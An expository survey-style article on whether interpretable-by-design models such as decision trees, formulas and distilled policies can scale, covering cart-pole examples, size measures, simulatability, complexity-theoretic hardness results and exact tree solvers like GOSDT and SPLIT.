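# The scalability of interpretable-by-design models such as decision trees and distilled policies

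## What readable models are and what it means for them to grow

Some machine-learning models, such as decision trees, short formulas, lists of if-then rules and small programs, have a form that a person can read. They are usually called interpretable-by-design models. They do the same jobs as other models, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan or steering a machine. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2024) uses "interpretability" only for this intrinsic property of a model, and "explainability" for operations that people carry out on a finished model to get some account of what it does.

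Readable models are appealing because an engineer can inspect them before anyone relies on them. But textbook examples are tiny, and it is not obvious that the same kinds of model can handle tasks with many inputs and still fit on a page.

### One task and three readable policies

Balancing a pole is a standard small example. A pole is hinged to a cart on a frictionless track, and a controller must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. In *Cart Pole*, the version in the widely used Gymnasium library of test tasks, the controller receives four numbers at every step: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. These four numbers make up the state, and the two pushes are the actions. A policy is any rule that maps each state to an action, from "always push left" to a large neural network.

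Each step earns a reward of 1. An episode, meaning one attempt, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The return is the total reward over an episode, which here equals the number of steps, so it is at most 500.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that looks for high-return policies by trial and error. Its standard formal model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that governs which state comes next, and a reward function. Glanois and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the problem to the learner not knowing the transition and reward functions in advance. Ordinary prediction fits the same model without the time steps, with input features in place of the state and a predicted label in place of the action.

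The smallest decision tree that can react to the pole asks one question:

```
Is the pole's angular velocity above 0?
    yes: push right
    no:  push left
```

The question is an internal node and the two answers are leaves. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), which introduced VIPER, a method for copying a policy into a tree, describes a cart-pole tree of this shape and counts it as 3 nodes, including the leaves. The threshold of 0 here is only an illustration.

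A formula fits on one line. Write θ for the pole's angle and ω for its angular velocity, in radians and radians per second:

```
push right if θ + 0.5 × ω > 0, otherwise push left
```

The 0.5 is again illustrative. For a program there is a real specimen, which Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, obtained by evolutionary search:

```
if θ > -0.02 and ω > -0.30: push right
else: push left
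```

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a program as a combination of control-flow constructs, such as conditionals and loops, and primitives that a reader can interpret.

Suppose θ is 0.03 and ω is −0.10. The tree pushes left because ω is below 0. The formula gives 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02, so it also pushes left. In the program, both conditions hold, so it pushes right. These are different policies, and a reader can work out by hand exactly which values of θ and ω make them push in different directions.

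Shahnazari and colleagues describe their rule as applying when the pole's angular velocity is positive, but it applies at any value above −0.30, including the −0.10 in the same state. Their paraphrase is slightly wrong even though the rule has only two conditions and states this threshold openly, which shows that people can misread a readable model.

A neural network for this task takes the same four numbers and returns the same two pushes. It multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a non-linear function, and repeats this layer by layer. The network that Shahnazari and colleagues trained for comparison has over 30,000 parameters. A person could do the arithmetic for one state, but would learn little about what the network does in the next state. *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) similarly contrasts thousands of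 composed non-linear operators with short symbolic expressions.

### Measures of size

Researchers usually use size as a proxy for readability, and they measure size in several ways. The depth of a tree is the number of tests in its longest chain. The node count is the total number of tests and leaves (the tree's end points), and the leaf count includes only the leaves.

When every test has two answers, a tree has exactly one more leaf than it has tests, so the number of leaves and the total number of nodes determine each other. A tree with 50 leaves always has 99 nodes, but its depth can range from 6, if it is well balanced, to 49, if each test splits off a single leaf. A completely filled tree of depth d has 2ᵈ leaves and 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 nodes. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis, gives 255 possible nodes for a tree of depth 7. At depth 20 the maximum is over two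 million, although any single decision still takes at most 20 tests.

Authors choose among these measures for different reasons. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses the number of leaves as its proxy for interpretability. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) caps depth to limit the longest path an auditor must trace. It also reports the number of leaves to show how many distinct levels of force remain after a tree replaces a smoothly varying control.

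The natural measure of a formula's size is its number of symbols, meaning operators, constants and variables, so θ + 0.5 × ω has five. Glanois and colleagues describe one method that capped its formulas at six symbols because the number of possible formulas grows very quickly as the limit rises. Shahnazari and colleagues count rules and predicates, where a predicate is one comparison of a state variable with a threshold. Their cart-pole program has one rule and two predicates. The same program drawn as a tree has depth 2, three leaves and five nodes. Its size could therefore be correctly reported as 1, 2, 3 or 5, depending on the measure.

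The kind of test also affects a tree's size and readability. An axis-aligned split compares one feature with a threshold, as in the small tree above. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, as the formula does, so a three-node tree can represent the whole formula. A tree with axis-aligned splits can only approximate that slanted boundary with a staircase, and each extra step requires another test. The oblique tree has fewer nodes, but each one takes more work to read.

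### What it takes to read a model

Most of this literature relies on the account of readability in Lipton's (2016) essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which separates transparency into three levels: the whole model (simulatability), its individual parts (decomposability), and the learning algorithm. A model is simulatable in the strict sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In practice, Lipton suggests, the person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time.

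Lipton proposes two senses of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction. The distinction matters for trees because the total number of nodes may grow much faster than the path from root to leaf. A filled tree of depth 20 is simulatable in the second sense, since anyone can follow 20 comparisons, but it is far too large to be simulatable in the first.

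Lipton concedes that what counts as a "reasonable" amount of time is subjective, but human cognition is limited enough that the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude. Lipton therefore concludes that no class of model is inherently readable. Deep trees, unwieldy rule lists and linear models with very many inputs could all be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A network for the cart with two hidden units and one output has 13 parameters, and one decision takes ten multiplications, a few additions and two evaluations of a non-linear function. A filled tree of depth 10 has 1,023 tests, each with its own feature and threshold. A single decision is at least as easy to work through in the tree, since it takes ten comparisons and no multiplication, but the network as a whole is far smaller. The tree still has an advantage in decomposability, because each test has a plain meaning,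 such as "the pole leans right by more than two degrees", whereas a hidden unit combines all four inputs into a number with no everyday name.

Lipton gives an argument, not an experiment on readers, and does not specify the size at which a tree stops being readable. Later authors have mostly adopted the condition and set their own limits. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), a paper on learning tree policies, describes only "sufficiently small" trees as simulatable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the maximum depth of ordinary trees to keep them simulatable, and for formulas it searches for expressions short enough to inspect directly.

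Lipton also wrote about prediction and left out reinforcement learning, where two things can make policies harder to read. First, the inputs may be hard to interpret. A reader can understand the four cart-pole numbers, but a camera image reaches the controller as thousands of pixel values, and a test on a single pixel explains very little. The VIPER paper's tree for the video game Pong uses positions and velocities extracted from the screen beforehand, so part of the work of making the policy readable was done before the tree was built. Second, each push changes the next state, so a reader who can work out every individual push may still be unable to predict the episode. Glanois and colleagues note that full simulatability in reinforcement learning would require simple inputs, a simple reward model and possibly a simple transition model as well as a simple policy, and that practical problems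 may not allow this.

### Direct and indirect approaches

Glanois and colleagues group methods for obtaining a readable policy into four families. Two of them use a neural network as the policy and push it towards a more intelligible form, through its architecture or through a penalty during training. The other two produce a policy that is itself a tree, a formula or a program.

In the direct approach, the designer decides in advance which policies count as readable and searches only among those. Shahnazari and colleagues work this way. Their method starts from random rule lists, mutates and recombines them, and scores each candidate policy π by

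```
fitness(π) = average return(π) − λ × number of predicates in π
```

The coefficient λ sets the penalty for complexity. With λ = 1 on the cart-pole task, an additional predicate is worth including only if it lengthens the average episode by more than one step.

The indirect approach first trains an unreadable policy with whatever algorithm works best, then trains a readable policy to copy it. This second stage is called policy distillation, with the neural network as teacher and the tree or program as student. It replaces one hard problem with two that are hopefully easier, because copying is ordinary supervised learning in which the teacher can provide the action to copy for any state. The trainer can often also use the teacher's value function, which estimates the return that follows from each action, to find the states where copying the wrong action would greatly reduce the return.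 *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same division in different terms, between learning an intrinsically interpretable policy and converting a non-interpretable one after training.

A tree trained to copy a network can either replace the network or explain it, and the two uses call for different tests. If the tree replaces the network as the controller, it should be judged by its return, and it can act differently from the network wherever that does no harm. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, the tree must match the network's behavior closely, because a tree that behaves differently doesn't explain the network even if it scores well.

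Glanois and colleagues argue that in the direct approach, finding a good policy and keeping it readable become "more and more contradictory" goals as problems get larger. They note that most work that produces a fully readable policy is limited to toy problems. The indirect approach makes a good policy easier to find, but they warn that a faithful copy may need a large tree. They leave open which approach is better.

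This is a judgement about a general tendency, based on reading the literature, from a survey whose first version dates from 2021. The staircase is one reason to expect the tendency, because more state variables allow more slanted boundaries between actions, and an axis-aligned tree needs extra nodes to approximate each one. But a large task can still have a simple solution. The same survey cites work in which simple linear policies were competitive with deep reinforcement learning, and it reports the view that in some domains a simple model performs as well as a complex one.

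### Three ways to fail

A task grows when it has more state variables, more actions or longer episodes, or, in prediction, more features and more data. A model grows when it has more nodes, rules or symbols. Readable models scale well if they grow only a little when tasks grow a great deal, which can fail to happen at three separate points.

A small, accurate tree may exist but be impossible to find in reasonable time, because the number of candidate trees rises steeply with depth and the number of features. Complexity proofs and solver running times on real data both provide evidence about how hard this search is. Hardness proofs concern the worst case, so they don't show how long the search will take on a particular dataset. Solver running times measure this directly, but a time on one dataset doesn't guarantee a similar time on another.

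The best readable policy found for a task may collect a lower return than a neural network does. Testing for this requires comparing their returns and stating the size of the readable policy. If a method trains one model and then converts it into a readable one, the comparison should also include the drop in return at conversion, known as information loss. A poor score may mean that no small tree does better, or that the search missed one that does. Only a method that can prove its tree optimal within the size limit can distinguish between these explanations.

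A model may still perform well after it has become too hard for anyone to follow, and only tests with people can show whether this has happened. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes the basic test, in which a person receives an input and tries to reproduce the model's output within a reasonable margin of error and time. There is no standard protocol. That paper used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while an earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's actual output. Node counts and similar automatic measures are much cheaper than recruiting participants, but they are evidence of readability only to the extent that studies with people show the two are correlated.

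Fixing one scaling problem can create another. A tree allowed to grow until it matches the network's return may become too large to read. A strict size cap keeps the tree readable but may lower its return, and finding the best tree under that cap can take a long time. It is therefore hard to assess a claim that a method scales unless running time, return and model size are all measured in the same runs.

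## What complexity theory proves about readable models

The standard reference on how hard it is to find small decision trees is Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest's 1976 paper, *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete*. Researchers often cite it for decision trees in general, but its proof covers a task that differs from ordinary machine learning.

### The 1976 theorem

A yes/no problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reasoning-Based Learning of Interpretable ML Models* that finding a small, accurate tree meets this condition, because a computer can count a candidate tree's nodes and run every example through it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would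 yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it.

Hyafil and Rivest studied identification, in which a decision tree must use yes/no tests from a given list to put each of n objects in its own leaf. In *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees*, Adler and Heeringa (2005) state the goal as minimizing the average number of tests per object. This is equivalent to minimizing the total path length, which is the sum of the depths of all the leaves.

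The proof converts exact cover by 3-sets, a known NP-complete problem, into a problem about trees. Exact cover by 3-sets asks whether, given a set of elements and a list of triples, some of the triples cover every element exactly once. In the conversion, each element becomes an object, and the proof adds three objects that belong to no triple. There is one test for each triple ("is the object in this triple?") and one for each object ("is it this one?").

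With six elements, the proof uses nine objects. If two triples divide the six elements between them, a tree can test one triple, then the other, and then separate each group of three objects with single-object tests. The leaf depths are 2, 3 and 3 in the first group and 3, 4 and 4 in each of the other two, for a total of 30. If no two triples do this, every tree has a total of at least 31. An algorithm that always found the best tree would therefore also solve the puzzle of whether such triples exist. *Decision Tree*, a teaching note that explains the proof, calls the minimised quantity the tree's height, but its formula adds one for every object that passes through a test, which gives the total path length.

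If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, the theorem rules out an algorithm that is exact and fast on every input. An algorithm could still be fast on most inputs, or quickly find a slightly worse tree. Adler and Heeringa analysed a greedy method that always picks the test that divides the remaining objects most evenly. They proved that, for n objects, its tree uses at most ln(n) + 1 times the minimum average number of tests, which is about 7.9 times for 1,000 objects.

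### Fitting labelled examples

Classification is easier in one respect, because objects with the same label can share a leaf, but finding the smallest tree that fits a set of labelled examples is still NP-hard. Gahlawat and Zehavi (2025), in *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers*, describe a short proof by Ordyniak and Szeider that uses the hitting set problem, which is to choose as few elements as possible so that every set in a given list contains at least one of them.

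Suppose a dataset contains one healthy person with no symptoms and many ill people with several symptoms each. On the path to the healthy person's leaf, every tested symptom is absent. Each ill person has to leave that path, so it must test at least one of that person's symptoms. The smallest tree therefore gives the smallest set of symptoms that includes at least one from each ill person, which is called a minimum hitting set.

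The greedy guarantee for identification does not apply to this task. Adler and Heeringa report that, for any constant c, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tree at most c ln(n) times the smallest possible size, unless some widely held beliefs in complexity theory are false.

Policy distillation does not avoid the problem in the worst case, even though the trainer can query the teacher network for the right answer on any input. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that finding a small tree stays NP-hard when the learner can query the target function freely and may be wrong on some small fixed fraction of inputs. It stays hard even if the learner receives the whole function written out as a tree and only has to find a smaller one. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends this to any constant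 factor, so, for example, finding a tree at most 100 times the necessary size is also NP-hard once the allowed error is small enough.

Faster algorithms exist if the learner may return a large tree. Koch and colleagues cite one by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler that runs in time n^O(log s) for n features and a target tree of size s, but the tree it returns can have around n^(log s) nodes, too many for a person to read.

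*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) shows that, if the "learning with errors" problem is as hard as assumed, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every decision tree with at most N leaves over N yes/no features from random examples, even if it may return any kind of model. Learning with errors is a problem about noisy linear equations that underlies much of modern cryptography. Because the result applies to algorithms that return neural networks as well as those that return trees, this part of the difficulty does not come from requiring a readable model.

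### Counting trees and limiting the search

Depth matters so much because the number of candidate trees grows doubly exponentially with it. A full tree of depth d has 2ᵈ − 1 tests. If each test can use any of 100 yes/no features, there are 100^(2ᵈ − 1) ways to assign features to tests.

| Depth | Tests | Assignments | Time to try all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10⁶ | 1 millisecond |
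| 3 | 7 | 10¹⁴ | 28 hours |
| 4 | 15 | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10¹³ years |

The count includes some trees that pointlessly repeat a test on the same path, but excluding them barely changes it. A good algorithm has less work to do than the count suggests, because once the first test is fixed, the two sides of the tree are separate problems, and solvers exploit this.

For any fixed depth, the number of possible trees grows polynomially with the number of features, as the third power at depth 2 and the fifteenth power at depth 4. A depth limit therefore makes the problem polynomial, but not necessarily practical. Parameterised complexity theory draws a finer distinction. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in some quantity k if an algorithm can solve it in time f(k) multiplied by a fixed power of the input size. The function f may grow very fast, but the exponent of the input size must not depend on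 k.

Gahlawat and Zehavi cite proofs that the problem is very unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable in either depth or the number of tests alone, even with yes/no features.

*The Influence of Dimensions on the Complexity of Computing Decision Trees* (Kobourov, Löffler and colleagues, 2022) studies the problem of finding the best tree when the number of features is limited. Every node of an axis-aligned tree corresponds to a box in feature space, and the best tree for a box consists of one cut plus the best trees for the two smaller boxes. The paper's algorithm starts with the smallest boxes and works upwards, storing each answer. With n examples and m features, it takes on the order of n^(2m+1) × m steps, which is polynomial for any fixed m. But for 1,000 examples, this bound is 2 × 10¹⁵ steps with two features and 4 × 10²⁷ with four, the number in the cart-pole task. Kobourov and colleagues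 also showed that, under standard assumptions, any algorithm's exponent must grow almost in proportion to m.

Limiting both the number of tests and the number of features works better than limiting only one. For trees with at most s tests on data with m features and n training examples, Kobourov and colleagues give a running time of about (s³m)ˢ multiplied by slightly more than n. With four features, the first factor is about 1.3 million for three tests and 9 × 10²¹ for seven, so running time grows much faster with tree size than with the amount of data. Ignatiev and colleagues describe the same pattern in dedicated solvers. These solvers run in time linear in the training data, and their bottlenecks are the number of features and the size or depth of the tree.

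Another useful limit is the number of features in which two differently labelled examples can differ. If this number and the number of tests are both small, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the tree must classify every example correctly. Gahlawat and Zehavi proved that if the tree may make errors, the problem is hard unless the number of errors is also small. Harviainen, Sommer and Sorge (2025) strengthened this hardness result in *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search*, showing that with errors allowed, the problem is hard even when all features are yes/no and differently labelled examples never differ in more than two of them.

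Exact search is even harder with oblique splits, which can cut at any slope. Kobourov and colleagues note that the problem is then NP-hard with just three features.

### Functions with no small tree

A better search cannot help if no small tree exists. The classic example is parity, which is 1 when an odd number of n bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. If the path to a leaf leaves one bit untested, flipping that bit changes the right answer but leads to the same leaf, so the leaf is wrong on one of the two inputs. Every path must therefore test all n bits, and the tree needs 2ⁿ leaves, or 1,024 for 10 bits and 1,048,576 for 20. Approximation does not help either, because a tree of depth n − 1 is right exactly half the time when all inputs are equally likely.

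A short program can still compute parity by counting the ones and reporting whether the count is odd. An oblique tree can also be small, because each test can compare the sum of the bits with a threshold. For 20 bits there are 21 possible sums, so 21 leaves and a depth of 5 are enough. The lower bound for axis-aligned trees is therefore not evidence against readable models in general.

Slanted boundaries have a similar effect on numerical features. Suppose that the right answer is yes when x > y, and that x and y are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each leaf of an axis-aligned tree covers a rectangle. If the diagonal crosses a rectangle over a horizontal distance w, the rectangle contains a square of side w that the diagonal cuts in half, so whichever answer the leaf gives is wrong on an area of at least w²/2. The distances w add up to 1 over all L leaves, and the total error is smallest when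 they are equal:

```
error ≥ L × (1/L)² / 2 = 1 / (2L)
```

A staircase of equal steps reaches this bound when L is even. Reducing the error to 1% requires 50 leaves, and reducing it to 0.1% requires 500, whereas an oblique tree classifies every point correctly with a single test. If the slanted boundary depends on m features, the number of leaves grows in proportion to (1/error)^(m−1), so with three features, making the error ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many leaves.

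### Rewriting a neural network as a tree

Oblique trees can reproduce many neural networks exactly. *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks* (Orfanos, 2023) gives a method for converting networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units have positive sums, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic.

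One of Orfanos's examples has two inputs, three hidden units and one output:

```
z₁ = −2.7x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.4
z₂ =  0.2x₁ + 2.0x₂ + 0.6
z₃ =  1.0x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.2
output = −2.0·max(0, z₁) − 2.4·max(0, z₂) + 1.2·max(0, z₃) + 1.4
```

The tree tests whether z₁ is positive, then z₂, then z₃. For the input x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = −0.5, these sums are −1.35, −0.30 and 1.75, so only the third unit is active. The leaf for that combination contains the formula 1.2·z₃ + 1.4, which simplifies to 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84. Both the tree and the network return 3.5. In a network with several layers, the same substitution turns each later unit into a weighted sum of the original inputs, with different weights on each branch.

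Every unit adds one level to the tree, so n units produce a depth of n and 2ⁿ paths. A network with 32 hidden units, small by current standards, becomes a tree with about 4.3 billion leaves. Many of these leaves may be unreachable. The example above has eight leaves, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one leaf is unreachable. Similarly, a network with four inputs and one hidden layer of 32 units can divide its input space into at most 41,449 regions, so removing the unreachable leaves would make its tree much smaller but still far too large to read.

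The conversion therefore shows that a model can be a tree and still be unreadable, as Lipton argued about deep trees. It does not show that the network's behaviour requires a large tree, because another tree might compute the same function with fewer tests, or approximate it with very few.

### Small trees for mazes

In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022), Yishay Mansour, Michal Moshkovitz and Cynthia Rudin studied mazes that are continuous m-dimensional spaces with k obstacles, where the state is the agent's position. They proved that for every such maze, a decision tree of depth O(log k + 2ᵐ) can represent an optimal policy. In a two-dimensional maze, doubling the number of obstacles adds only a constant number of tests to the longest path through the tree. Restricting the policy to a tree of this depth does not reduce the best achievable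 return.

The proof requires oblique splits, and the result is useful only in few dimensions because the term 2ᵐ is 4 in a two-dimensional maze but 1,024 when m is 10. The bound also applies only to depth. A tree whose depth is proportional to log k can have a number of leaves that grows as some power of k, so a person could follow any one decision in a crowded maze but might not be able to understand the whole policy. The theorem proves that the tree exists, but not that a learner starting without a map would find it.

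Nearby positions in a maze usually have the same best move, a geometric structure that parity lacks. How far the result extends to other control tasks depends on whether their optimal policies also divide the state space into fairly few simple regions.

### The cost of explaining a decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a single decision. It assumes yes/no features and outputs. Its results for trees also apply to a broader class, free binary decision diagrams, in which branches may merge again but no path tests the same feature twice.

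| Question about a decision | Trees and free diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would reverse it? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features guarantee it? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
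| If some features are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems whose "no" answers are easy to check. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP. The class #P consists of the counting versions of NP problems.

In a decision tree, it is easy to find the smallest change to an input that reverses the model's answer. A computer can check each leaf with the opposite answer and count how many features would have to change to reach it, which takes at most 50 comparisons in a tree with 50 leaves. In a linear model, the computer can flip the most influential features until the answer changes. There is no such shortcut for neural networks in general.

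Finding the smallest sufficient set of features is hard even for plain trees, because a method for doing so would also solve the hitting set problem, which is to find the fewest elements that include at least one from each set in a list. Given such a list, one can build a tree that uses extra features to select one set and then outputs 1 only if all of that set's elements are 1. When every feature is 0, the tree outputs 0. Fixing at least one element of each set at 0 guarantees that output. Fixing a selecting feature rules out only one set, so it never reduces the number of features needed. The smallest sufficient set is therefore as large as the smallest hitting set, and the tree is not much larger than the list.

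All four questions are at least as easy to answer for trees and linear models as for networks, but neither trees nor linear models are easier than the other on every question. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that this is the right definition of interpretability. The complexity classes describe how a computer's work grows with the size of the model, so they are of little use for judging one small network or one enormous tree, and they don't directly measure how easily people can read a model.

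An easier goal is to find a set of features that guarantees the tree's output and from which none can be dropped, even if a different set would be smaller. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) applied this standard to the common practice of explaining a tree's output by the path that led to it. They found that paths often include tests that aren't needed to guarantee the output.

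Izza and colleagues proved that a path through a decision tree can contain arbitrarily many tests that aren't needed to explain the decision, even when the tree is as small as possible. Suppose that a lender refuses anyone who has defaulted before or has no income. The smallest tree first tests for a default and then, if there was none, for income. An applicant refused at the second test follows the path "no default, no income, refuse", but the lack of income alone is enough for a refusal. If there were 20 separate grounds for refusal, the longest path in the smallest tree would contain 20 tests, and the last answer alone could be the complete reason. Izza and colleagues also found redundant tests in published textbook trees and in trees from solvers that guarantee optimality.

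Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That criterion is narrower than simulatability, since a reader can still follow a path with redundant tests to the right answer. However, redundant tests can mislead the reader about why the answer is right. A program can eliminate them by trying to remove each test in turn and checking whether the remaining ones still guarantee the output. Izza and colleagues proved that this takes polynomial time, and in their experiments the time was negligible.

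### Worst cases and ordinary data

Hardness proofs rely on specially constructed inputs, and some of these become easy once the tree is allowed errors. In the dataset with one healthy person, a tree that fits every example may need many tests, but a tree allowed one mistake can be a single leaf that labels everyone ill. Gahlawat and Zehavi point out this problem in the original construction, and they had to build a more elaborate one to prove hardness with errors allowed.

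The difficulty of learning a tree also depends on the distribution of the data. Koch and colleagues contrast their theorem, which allows any distribution, with an earlier algorithm for inputs that are all equally likely. With queries, that algorithm finds an accurate tree in time poly(n) × s^O(log log s), which is nearly polynomial. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) explains that the algorithm has few candidates to consider at each step because any tree can be pruned until every remaining test uses a feature with substantial influence on the output. Real data are rarely uniform, because features such as income and age are correlated. The algorithm's speed, like the hardness theorem, therefore does not predict how hard it is to learn a tree from a real dataset.

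Harviainen and colleagues took trees that standard heuristics had built on ordinary datasets and searched exhaustively for the best change to a single test, changing either its threshold alone or both its feature and its threshold. Some trees improved, but the number of errors usually fell only slightly, so the heuristics had stopped close to a local optimum on these benchmarks. A very different tree of the same size could still be much better, and a search that changes one test at a time would not find it.

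## Solver benchmarks for small, accurate trees

Unlike a search that changes one test at a time, an exact solver accounts for every tree within a size limit, though it builds only a small fraction of them. The first exact solvers could handle a few hundred examples. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best current ones handle hundreds of thousands.

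### The objective and the search

GOSDT, a widely used solver from 2020, looks for the tree T with the lowest value of

```
cost(T) = (misclassified examples) / N + λ × (number of leaves)
```

among all trees up to a given depth, where N is the number of training examples. The coefficient λ is the price of a leaf. With 1,000 examples and λ = 0.01, one leaf costs as much as ten errors. Since a split adds one leaf, it must remove more than ten errors to be worth making. Other solvers control size differently. MurTree (2022) minimises errors under a hard limit on the number of nodes, and DL8.5 (2020) limits depth without charging for leaves. In every case "optimal" refers to the training examples, and the optimal tree may not be the best one on new data.

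The search uses dynamic programming, which solves each small problem once and combines the answers. Each subproblem consists of a set of examples and a remaining depth. Because the two sides of a split are separate subproblems, the solver can try every feature as the next test and add up the objective values of the two sides.

Branch and bound lets the solver skip most of this work. For each subproblem, it keeps an upper bound (the objective value of the best tree found so far) and a lower bound that no tree can beat. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) states the pruning rule that a split cannot be the best if the lower bounds for its two sides add up to more than the upper bounds for the two sides of another split.

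Suppose 400 of 1,000 loan applicants defaulted and λ = 0.01, so each leaf adds a penalty equal to 10 errors. A single leaf that predicts repayment for everyone makes 400 errors, for a total of 410. The solver first tries the test "any earlier default?", which sends 450 applicants one way, of whom 70 repaid, and 550 the other way, of whom 20 defaulted. With one leaf on each side, the total is (70 + 10) + (20 + 10) = 110, so the best tree starting with this test has a total of at most 110.

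The solver then tries "income above 30,000?". Both sides contain far more than ten applicants of each kind, so each side must add at least 20 to the total, either as a single leaf with more than ten errors or as a subtree with two or more leaves. The combined minimum of 40 is below 110, so the solver keeps the test for now. Next it finds that the best subtree for the low-income side adds 95, from 65 errors and three leaves. With the minimum of 20 for the other side, the total is at least 115, which is more than 110. The solver can therefore drop the income test without searching the high-income side, which has about 10¹⁴ candidate subtrees in a depth-4 tree with 100 yes/no features.

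Caching also avoids repeated work. Applicants with a low income and an earlier default form the same group whichever question comes first, and three tests can produce the same group in six different orders. The solver stores its result for each group and reuses it when the group comes up again, which takes a lot of memory.

These techniques work well until there are too many features or levels. van der Linden and colleagues timed STreeD, a general dynamic-programming solver, on synthetic data. At depth 4, it could handle within two hours about 250 yes/no features with 100,000 examples, or 150 features with a million examples. They consider trees deeper than 5 hard to learn optimally. Quant-BnB (2022), which accepts continuous features directly and computes bounds for whole ranges of thresholds, is limited to depth 3.

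### Exact at the top and greedy below

The usual alternative is a greedy algorithm such as CART (1984). At each node, CART picks the split that leaves the two sides purest and never revisits the choice. It takes a fraction of a second on most datasets. Babbar and colleagues' method, SPLIT, combines the two approaches.

The user chooses a full depth, such as 5, and a shallower lookahead depth, such as 2. SPLIT runs the GOSDT search down to the lookahead depth. At each node there, it fits a greedy subtree to the examples that reach the node and sets both bounds to the subtree's objective value, so that the subproblem counts as solved. Once the search has settled the top of the tree, SPLIT replaces each greedy subtree with an optimal one. With depths of 5 and 2, the work in both stages grows as the third power of the number of features, compared with the fifth power for a full search. For 100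 features, the full search takes 10,000 times as much work, ignoring constant factors.

Choosing splits greedily does much less harm near the leaves than near the root. The root test determines which examples every later test receives, while a test just above the leaves affects only the few examples that reach it, and no later test depends on it. Parity of two bits is an extreme case. Neither bit alone predicts the answer, so a greedy algorithm may split on an irrelevant feature at the root. After a split on one bit, however, the other bit separates the examples perfectly, so the greedy choice is correct. Babbar and colleagues proved that on some data SPLIT is almost always right while a purely greedy tree is barely better than chance.

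They also checked whether ordinary data behave this way. For six datasets, they enumerated the near-optimal trees and counted how many tests at each level matched the choice a greedy algorithm would have made. The share generally rose towards the leaves. Because enumeration is slow, they had to cut each dataset to between 20 and 25 yes/no features, so the result is weaker evidence about data with hundreds of features.

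SPLIT was often more than 100 times as fast as other solvers. On a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, GOSDT took around 1,000 seconds and SPLIT around 10. LicketySPLIT, a variant that looks one level ahead at every node, took about one second. The advantage disappears when λ is so high that the best tree has only a few leaves, but then all the methods finish in about a second.

With λ = 0.001, the objective for SPLIT's trees (training error plus λ per leaf) was only about 0.001 above the optimum, which is equivalent to one extra error per thousand training examples or one extra leaf. On test data, SPLIT's trees were consistently among the best available combinations of error and leaf count. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, SPLIT took about a second to find a tree with fewer than ten leaves and a test error of 31.9%. A greedy method with a specially tuned splitting rule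 took ten minutes per setting and reached 31.6% with about ten leaves.

### The moving-horizon method

Babbar and colleagues tested SPLIT on trees up to depth 6, with features already converted to binary. Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*, aimed for deeper trees and kept the continuous features.

The method starts from a CART tree. For each candidate split at the root, it runs CART on both sides and adds up the errors, then it keeps the split with the lowest total. It repeats this search at each child of the root, using only the examples that reach that child, and so on down the tree. A depth-8 tree requires at most 127 of these searches. A new subtree replaces the old one only if it makes fewer errors, so the final tree never fits the training data worse than the original CART tree.

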